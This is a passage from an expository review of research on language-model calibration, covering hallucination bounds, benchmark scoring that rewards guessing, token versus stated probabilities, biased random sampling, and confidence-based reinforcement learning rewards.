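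Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition mathematics; TriviaQA; and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The prompts contained five solved examples and called for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, for up to 10,000 questions per set. Over 650 evaluations gave this pattern:

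| Version | Word, phrase or sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had found that calibration on multiple-choice tests improved with model size. The proposed explanation fits the new result, because a small model can have very little knowledge and still predict what it will write.

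The comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B also fits, because the clear loss of calibration came with DPO, their only training stage that doesn't minimise cross-entropy. However, the comparison covers only one line of models.

In another experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition about self-prediction. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each answer style, they trained a small LoRA adapter on GSM8K to predict, straight after the question, the distribution of the original model's final answers. For chain-of-thought answers, the adapter had to skip the reasoning. They then compared each adapter's predictions with the original model's answers on 2,000 new questions. Where the predictions were poor, the original model also tended to be badly calibrated. A developer could in principle use this test to predict miscalibration without an answer key.

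The experiment gave only 15 data points, all from one family of models and one set of questions. Most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought answers, which differ from direct answers in other ways too. The smallest model is especially informative because when it answered in full sentences without reasoning, its adapter predicted badly and its calibration was also poor.

The explanation also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that base models could well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make wrong answers likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but the prompts listed the possible answers.

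### When the model reasons first

A chain of thought is useful because it lets a model reach answers it couldn't give directly. For the same reason, the model often can't predict its answer from the question alone, so the condition for calibration isn't met. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered directly, so mathematics itself isn't the cause.

The result is underconfidence because the most common answer can be right much more often than a single chain is. Suppose each chain has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer to a problem, and no wrong answer has more than a 5% chance. Of 50 chains, about 30 will agree on the right answer and only two or three on any other. The most common answer will be right almost every time, but the semantic confidence will stay near 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer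 was nearly always right but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Training could lower the loss by making the right answer more probable, but the model would have to favour the first steps towards that answer before working out where they lead.

A user who sees only one chain might look instead at the probability of its final answer. But the reasoning has usually settled that answer, so a model that miscalculates 7 × 8 as 54 early on may give "54" a probability near 1 at the end. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the tokens of the final answer with the tokens of the whole response, reasoning included. They tested five post-trained models on three sets of mathematics problems and used the average token probability as the confidence. These are some of the results:

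| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, final answer | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 |

For the Qwen3 models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final answer is almost the same as the share of wrong answers. On GSMHard, for instance, Qwen3 8B got 19.0% of the problems wrong and had an ECE of 0.190. This happens when a model gives every final answer a probability close to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

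Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama's token probabilities on GSM8K. The average starts at about the same level for right and wrong responses, then tends to rise in those that end correctly and fall in those that don't, so many small differences along the way add up to a useful signal.

However, the low calibration errors on the easier sets may be partly luck. Llama's accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard, and its ECEs are consistent with an average confidence of around 0.8 on both. Fluent text consists largely of predictable tokens, so its average token probability is high even when the problem is too hard for the model. On an easy test, accuracy is also high, so the two can happen to be close.

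Ma and colleagues also found hidden uncertainty in the final answers themselves. They kept a response fixed and recomputed the probabilities of its answer tokens several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. A confidence score based on how much these probabilities varied had an ECE of 0.152 for Llama on GSMHard, compared with 0.622 for the plain probabilities. The method needs about five extra passes and a separate setting for each model and test.

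Isotonic regression is an option that takes less computation. It uses problems with known answers to map each confidence to a more realistic one, without reversing the order of any two. It reduced the ECE of Llama's final answers on GSMHard to 0.064, but the correction fitted to GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189.

### Why a calibrated model can still produce falsehoods

Someone who gives every date a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but will almost always be wrong when naming a date. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this kind of case to derive a minimum rate of falsehoods for base models. They measure calibration against text rather than an answer key, and call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a fraction z of natural text.

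They assume error-free training data and consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from other facts. The argument uses a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 200 of 1,000 facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of the facts in further text will be new to the model.

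A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't tell which of these are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, and provided that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

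where M is the share of facts that appear once, F the number of facts, H the number of possible falsehoods and n the size of the training data. The last two terms are tiny if the training data are large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, where models can learn rules, or to facts that appear many times in the training data. The titles of articles usually appear more than once, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often invented them. There must be other causes, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title.

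In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their proof turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts an answer as valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. They test this classifier on an equal mixture of valid answers and random errors, and show that

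error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong answers, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For a birthday, E is 364. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the classifier can't do better than guessing, so its error rate is about 1/2. A calibrated model that always names a date will then be wrong almost every time. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

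They expect δ to be small after pretraining for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration. δ is the size of the loss's slope when one scales up every probability above the threshold, so a large δ would mean that the loss could still be easily reduced.

### Can a model avoid these falsehoods?

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than its conclusion. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. The bound therefore applies to base models, and developers can later train a model to abstain. The birthday example comes from a chat model, so the bound alone can't explain it.

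Kalai and Vempala see GPT-4 as an example of the trade-off, because its post-training reduced hallucinations and worsened calibration. But a model can lose calibration by abstaining more often or by guessing with too much confidence, and only abstaining prevents falsehoods. The chart of GPT-4's calibration comes from a multiple-choice test, so it is weak evidence of whether the model lost calibration by abstaining more often.

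Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen statements. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − d, the false share of the probability that the model gives to unseen statements is at least 1 − K/(d·U). With 1,000 possible truths, a million unseen statements and d at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that this share is 98% or more. More training data can't remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate.

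This result assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, where a model can use what it has learned to tell true statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava ran an experiment that doesn't meet this assumption, using very simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced new text, the more often judges said its output couldn't be a review. The experiment tested whether text was plausible, so it provides little evidence about factual errors in large models. Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucinations even if the model keeps producing new text.

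*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats confident hallucinations as a form of miscalibration. It distinguishes four types of calibration: whether samples match a specified distribution, whether confidence matches correctness, whether outputs cover the range of valid responses, and whether a model judges its own competence accurately. Its claim about hallucinations concerns confidence and correctness, whereas Kalai and Vempala compare a model's output with text, so both can be right even though they seem to disagree. For example, a model that names one wrong birthday with 0.95 confidence is miscalibrated, but one that spreads its answers evenly over the year is calibrated even though it is almost always wrong.

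The second model's falsehoods are much easier to detect. If it names a random date 50 times, the most common date will usually appear only two or three times, for a semantic confidence of about 0.05. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates were a similar warning, though a user who asked only once would have missed it. Calibration can't prevent falsehoods, but it can make repeated sampling a reliable way to detect that a model lacks the answer.

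### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to admit ignorance, but the most common tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

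OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but if each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for the newer model.

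Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions of existing tests and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses three points at a threshold of 0.75 and nine at 0.9. A model does best at every threshold if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold, and it doesn't have to state a probability to do this.

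*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It compared four models with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This check is a crude form of semantic confidence. The table shows average scores under ordinary accuracy scoring, and under scoring that deducts one point for each wrong answer, with the penalty either unstated or stated in the prompt.

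| Model | Accuracy, without → with check | Unstated penalty, without → with check | Stated penalty, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces falsehoods. Models also scored better without the check when the prompt stated the penalty.

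Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated penalties are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. The experiment also shows that instructions alone don't make current models cautious enough. When the prompt specified a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

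## Coin flips: the probability of a sentence and of the event it reports

The result of a coin toss is a matter of chance, unlike the answer to a quiz question. People would also like to read the chances of such events from token probabilities, for example the chance that a customer will cancel an order. This works only if the probability that a model writes a sentence matches the probability of the event the sentence reports, and the two can differ even in a model that predicts text perfectly.

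### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2026) use a biased coin to explain how the probability of a sentence differs from that of the event it reports. The example appears in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper that builds on their earlier article. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. People who write about the tosses mention 90% of the heads but only 45% of the tails, so the text records 54 heads and 18 tails. A base model trained on this text should continue "The coin landed on" with "heads" at a probability of 54/72, or 0.75. This matches the share of heads in the text but is higher than the 0.6 rate at which the coin lands heads.

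Suppose a user asks the model to guess the next toss. A model that always answers "heads" will be right 60% of the time, while one that answers "heads" in 60% of its runs will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training that rewards correct guesses therefore pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1.

The user could instead ask for the chance of heads, and the model could write "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the model outputs a probability rather than an outcome. The most accurate answer is now the chance itself, so rewarding accuracy no longer distorts it. The token probability of "60%" should be close to 1 because "60%" is the best answer, so it doesn't measure the coin's chance of heads.

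| What the user wants | Best probability of "heads" | Suitable training | Suitable prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continuation like human text | 0.75 | Pretraining | The start of a passage |
| The best single guess | 1 | Instruction tuning | A question, with or without solved examples |
| The chance of the event | 0.6, written out as "60%" | Instruction tuning | A request to state the probability |

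A base model's probabilities could also match the coin's if writers saw every toss and reported each one faithfully. Heads would then make up 60% of the reports in the text and 60% of the model's continuations. Wagner and Abend think this seldom happens outside toy examples. Guesses by people who didn't see the toss would match the coin's probabilities only if the guessers estimated them correctly and then chose "heads" or "tails" at random in proportion to their estimate, which nobody trying to guess correctly has a reason to do.

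The ICML 2026 version of *Express Your Doubts* concludes that second-order prediction is "the only theoretically sound method" for getting the probabilities of events from a language model. The May 2026 preprint states this more cautiously and makes an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose.

### Why quiz questions are different

This conclusion is consistent with the evidence that base models' probabilities often match their accuracy on factual questions, once we account for where the uncertainty comes from and what the training text contains.

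Australia's capital is fixed, so if a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, the missing 0.3 comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Quiz answers that appear in text alongside their questions are nearly always correct, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth. In Wagner and Abend's terms, the writer has observed the outcome and reports it faithfully. Cross-entropy training therefore favours probabilities that match the model's accuracy. But the same model could give "heads" a probability of 0.75 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, because writers report coin tosses selectively.

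The two cases also need different checks. A single quiz question cannot confirm or refute a probability of 0.7, but a single prompt about a coin with a known bias has a correct distribution to compare with the model's.

For models trained to give the best answer, Wagner and Abend go further and call the usual complaint about overconfidence "a category error". In their example, two models answer a question about a person's date of birth, one flatly and the other with a statement of uncertainty. If both are trained to be right as often as possible, both should give the most likely date every time and express any uncertainty in the wording. We should then expect a token probability far above the chance of being right.

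This fits the loss of calibration in many chat models, but the argument proves less than it may seem to. Wagner and Abend list Kadavath and colleagues among the papers that found language models poorly calibrated, although that paper found its largest base models well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues also showed that inflated probabilities can still rank answers well. The argument is a good reason not to read a chat model's 0.95 as a 95% chance that its answer is correct, but the number may still help predict whether it is.

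### Marbles, dice and cards

If a prompt states the odds, a model can match them without outside facts about the world. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models this way in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. One kind of prompt described someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of, for example, 17 red and 99 blue ones, and ended just before the colour was named. Another kind used the same numbers in short stories, such as one about lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The researchers added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same word, such as "red" and "Red", and compared the total with the odds in the prompt.

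GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% when there were 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, though the right figure is about 50%. The table compares some of the chat models with simple rules by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the right one. A score of 0 is perfect.

| Model or rule | Marbles | Stories |
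|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100% on the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | 0.60 |

None of the 12 models did better than always putting 70% on the larger number, or even than assigning probabilities at random. The OpenAI models did worse on the stories partly because they gave more probability to words other than the two options.

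Wagner and Abend could reply that a model asked to complete such a sentence should name the more common colour. But Lovering and colleagues had told the chat models to match the numbers, and many of the errors don't look like good guesses either. GPT-4o-mini's choices varied with the order of the colours in the prompt, which is irrelevant to accuracy. It tended to choose the colour with the larger number when white came first, and the first colour, whatever the numbers were, when white came second.

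Chat training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme. It reduced their entropy on the marble problems by an average of 0.50 bits, a large drop given that the correct distributions average only 0.81 bits. The base models are harder to judge, because they gave the two colours a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested models on familiar games of chance without stating the odds. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten requests, such as rolling a die or picking a card, and told the models to reply only with the result. In a second version of each request, they added a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Each model answered each version five times. The table shows the average probability GPT-4.1 assigned to its answers.

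| Request | Correct probability | Plain request | With "fair" or "uniformly at random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.36 | 0.028 |

Every answer was a possible outcome, but all ten coin flips came up heads and all ten rolls were a 4. The extra words helped most when there were many possible outcomes and barely helped with the coin.

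DeepSeek's figures should be read with more caution, because the reported probabilities may not describe how the model chose its answers. Its answer to the plain die request had an average probability of only 0.3, yet the model gave that answer five times out of five. If 0.3 were the real chance, this would happen in fewer than one in 400 sets of five tries.

In follow-up chats, GPT-4.1 gave the probability of its 4 as one in six. This is right for a fair die, and much better than the token probability of 0.96, but badly wrong for the model's own choice of 4. Second-order prediction therefore passes this test for events in the world, though the test is easy, since it consists of a handful of chats about textbook odds.

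Newer models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker can't predict the choice. In 1,024 separate runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never picked A or D. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random choice. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings didn't fix such biases.

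Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for numbers from 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. Results were slightly better, with a median pass rate of 7%, when a model produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, where it can balance new numbers against earlier ones. Gu and colleagues likewise got fairly even digits from Gemini 2.5 Pro by including all its previous choices in the prompt.

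Post-training is the most likely cause. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B assigned a probability of 66% to a single digit. Its base version assigned every digit between 5% and 14%, much closer to the correct 10%. OLMo 3 7B showed the same contrast, with 69% on one digit after post-training. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) also identifies post-training as a main cause and cites earlier work in which base models were better at producing random numbers.

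### Teaching a model to sample

If training causes the problem, different training might remove it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained small LoRA adapters for 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. In each prompt, they named a distribution and its parameters and asked for exactly one random number. They trained the adapters on 24 families of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and kept another 12 for testing.

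They compared two methods. The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of every token. Suppose each digit is a token, and a distribution gives 12 a probability of 0.3, 15 a probability of 0.2 and 30 a probability of 0.5. The first digit should then be 1 or 3, with probability 0.5 each. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.6 or 5 with probability 0.4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these targets.

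The hard-target method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so it needs no such calculation. This is the faithful-report route from the coin example, with a computer program in place of the writers. The method took about ten times as many training steps.

Both methods cut the sampling error on the 12 new families by a median factor of two to four. The improvement also carried over to everyday requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city. For Qwen3-14B, the average number of possible first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 with soft targets and to 194 with hard ones. Among 100 answers to the same request, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with hard ones.

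The two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model did not improve; they gave fewer distinct answers after training. Many models also became worse at school mathematics, possibly because the training consisted of short answers without reasoning.

These results weaken the claim that second-order prediction is the only sound method. Wagner and Abend argue that removing a bias from token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss, while written probabilities improve as the model gets better. Baldelli and colleagues changed the data with little effort, and the token probabilities moved much closer to the right distributions, including kinds of distribution the models had not seen in training.

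The experiment doesn't help with probabilities that nobody has stated. Training a model to follow "heads with probability 0.6" teaches it nothing about a coin whose bias isn't in the prompt. The model would have to estimate that bias from other evidence, and this training doesn't check such estimates. A probability that the model writes out also depends on that estimate, and Wagner and Abend don't claim that current models estimate well. They recommend having the model reason its way to a probability, for instance by fitting a simple statistical model.

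So a written probability is the better default for the chance of an event, because it is at least an estimate of that chance. A token probability can serve instead if someone has trained the model for that purpose and compared its probabilities with real outcomes. A program that only needs a random choice needs neither, because it can draw the outcome itself from the stated odds, which takes little compute and follows those odds exactly.

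### What text leaves out

Invented reports of coin flips are a simple case of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention the unusual and skip the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats a standard example: "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe".

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias with colours. In a large collection of books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". A model that matched these frequencies exactly would split its probability between the two colours as 81% green and 19% yellow. The researchers asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with word counts and with the predictions of early text-only models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

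For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the word counts and only 0.40 with the human ratings. Writers also gave a colour in only 5.6% of their mentions of these objects, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as cars and shirts.

The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the human ratings from a model's internal representations. Models trained on images as well as text gave better predictions. The classifier for CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, reached an average correlation of 0.64 on new objects, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model.

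These text-only models are outdated, and their errors don't show what a current chat model would answer if asked the colour of a ripe banana. Text that answers a direct question like this does state the obvious fact. The bias is more of a danger when someone reads the probability of a word in a running sentence as an estimate of how common something is. Adding images may not remove the bias entirely, because people who write captions also leave things out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* argues that larger vision-language models don't overcome this.

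### What text gets wrong

Writers also repeat mistakes. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said the Earth was round, 10% said it was flat and 10% weren't sure. If a model reproduced these shares, one user in ten would read that the Earth is flat, with no sign of doubt. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single answer that includes both what people believe and what the evidence shows. When the question is whether the Earth is flat, the model's probability should be based on the evidence, not on the 10% share in the survey.

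The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the probability that the answer is right. Suppose 101 people answer a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they have all picked up the same false story, even a majority of 90% can be wrong. A model can't distinguish these cases using only the frequencies of the answers.

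TruthfulQA tests for this kind of error. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who introduced it in 2021, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate text better also reproduce more of its mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the same set. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they gave the model lists of options that included the true answer, even if few writers would have given it unprompted.

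Instruction tuning should reduce the problem in newer models, because the people who write or rate the answers can check them, but it can't help with misconceptions those people share.

### When the right answer is an unlikely string

Common text can pull a model away from the right answer even when opinions and chance play no part. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, many with a single answer that follows from a fixed rule. They then varied how likely the right answer was as a piece of text. These are two of GPT-4's results:

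| Task | Accuracy, likely answer | Accuracy, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |

In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a message by moving each letter 12 places back in the alphabet. The right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, a version of the cipher that is over 100 times more common on the internet.

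*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that McCoy and colleagues derived the effect from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well an answer fits the input, and the second is how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model is unsure of the cipher, so that the coded message fits the right sentence only 50 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 200 times more common, it becomes four times as likely as the right one, and the model will write it with a probability of 0.8. That probability would look like confidence in the decoding, but most of it would come from how common the sentence is. McCoy and colleagues measured accuracy, not the probability of wrong answers, so the claim that a wrong answer can get a high probability is an inference from their explanation. A model that applies the rule without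 error would not have this problem, because no wrong sentence would fit the input at all.

Reasoning brings models closer to that state. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. GPT-4's scores are therefore a poor guide to what reasoning models can do. But o1 was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was likely.

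## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

If a model's most probable answers tend to be right, training it to favour them should improve it. Researchers can test this by giving the model questions without an answer key and rewarding its most confident answers. This is a stronger test than measuring calibration, because the only information about the right answers comes from the model's own probabilities. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the training will only make the model more confident in its mistakes. In 2025, several groups reported large gains from this kind of training, but studies published in 2026 found that the gains often disappear when the training continues.

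### Three rewards

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which rewards low entropy. Token entropy has the same formula as semantic entropy, with tokens in place of meanings. For a response of T tokens, with p(v) as the probability of token v at position t,

RENT reward = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

This is the average entropy with a minus sign, so its highest possible value is 0.

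Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far each distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. With V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary,

self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V·p(v))

Both formulas use the whole distribution at each position, but they weight it differently. RENT weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty counts all tokens equally, so it rises sharply when unlikely tokens become even less likely. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the two rewards can rank the same distributions in opposite orders:

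| Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | RENT reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | −0.70 | 1.67 |

RENT gives the higher reward to the distribution that clearly favours Canberra, while Intuitor gives it to the one split between two cities, with almost no probability on the third.

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. This rewards the answer with the highest semantic confidence and does not use the token probabilities. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays or code.

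All three rewards can replace the answer key in GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation, so only differences between responses to the same question matter. A badly overconfident model can still learn from these rewards, as long as its better responses are the more confident ones.

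### A right majority and a wrong one

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority reward does to a model's probabilities. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check against an answer key.) If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is again the weight of the penalty on change, the best new probability is

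p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose that β is 1 and the model works on two problems. On problem A, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On problem B, it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. Applying the formula repeatedly gives these probabilities:

| Updates | A: right answer | B: most common wrong answer | B: right answer |
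|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The reward rises on problem B just as it does on problem A, so a developer without an answer key couldn't tell the two apart. A real training step moves the model only part of the way to the new probability, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if every step raises it and the majority never changes. They call this sharpening because it strengthens the model's existing preferences.

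Sharpening moves a model's accuracy on a single attempt towards the accuracy of its majority vote. In the example, average accuracy rises from 45% towards 50%, because the majority answer is right on one of the two problems. Even a perfectly calibrated model can become more accurate this way, just as someone guessing tosses of the biased coin does better by always saying "heads" than by saying it 60% of the time. But the model would then give all its answers a probability near 1, so it would no longer be calibrated.

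The potential gain is larger when a chain of thought leaves a base model underconfident, because the majority answer is then right far more often than a single attempt. Nakkiran and colleagues found this underconfidence in school mathematics.

### The gains of 2025

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Apart from GSM8K, which has separate training questions, they trained and tested each model on the same questions, without showing it the answers. A model can lose points on such tests just by writing its answer in the wrong format, so they also trained versions that earned a reward only for the correct format. These are some of the results:

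| Model and test | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38.1% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AMC | 22.1% | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 6.1% | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Better formatting explains some of the improvement, but RENT usually added more.

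Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared the three rewards with random ones on Qwen2.5 7B. The model's average score on five tests rose from 50.2% before training to 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with Intuitor, 55.9% with majority voting and 57.7% with RENT. Random rewards therefore achieved about a third of RENT's gain without using the model's confidence. RENT's lead over majority voting came entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

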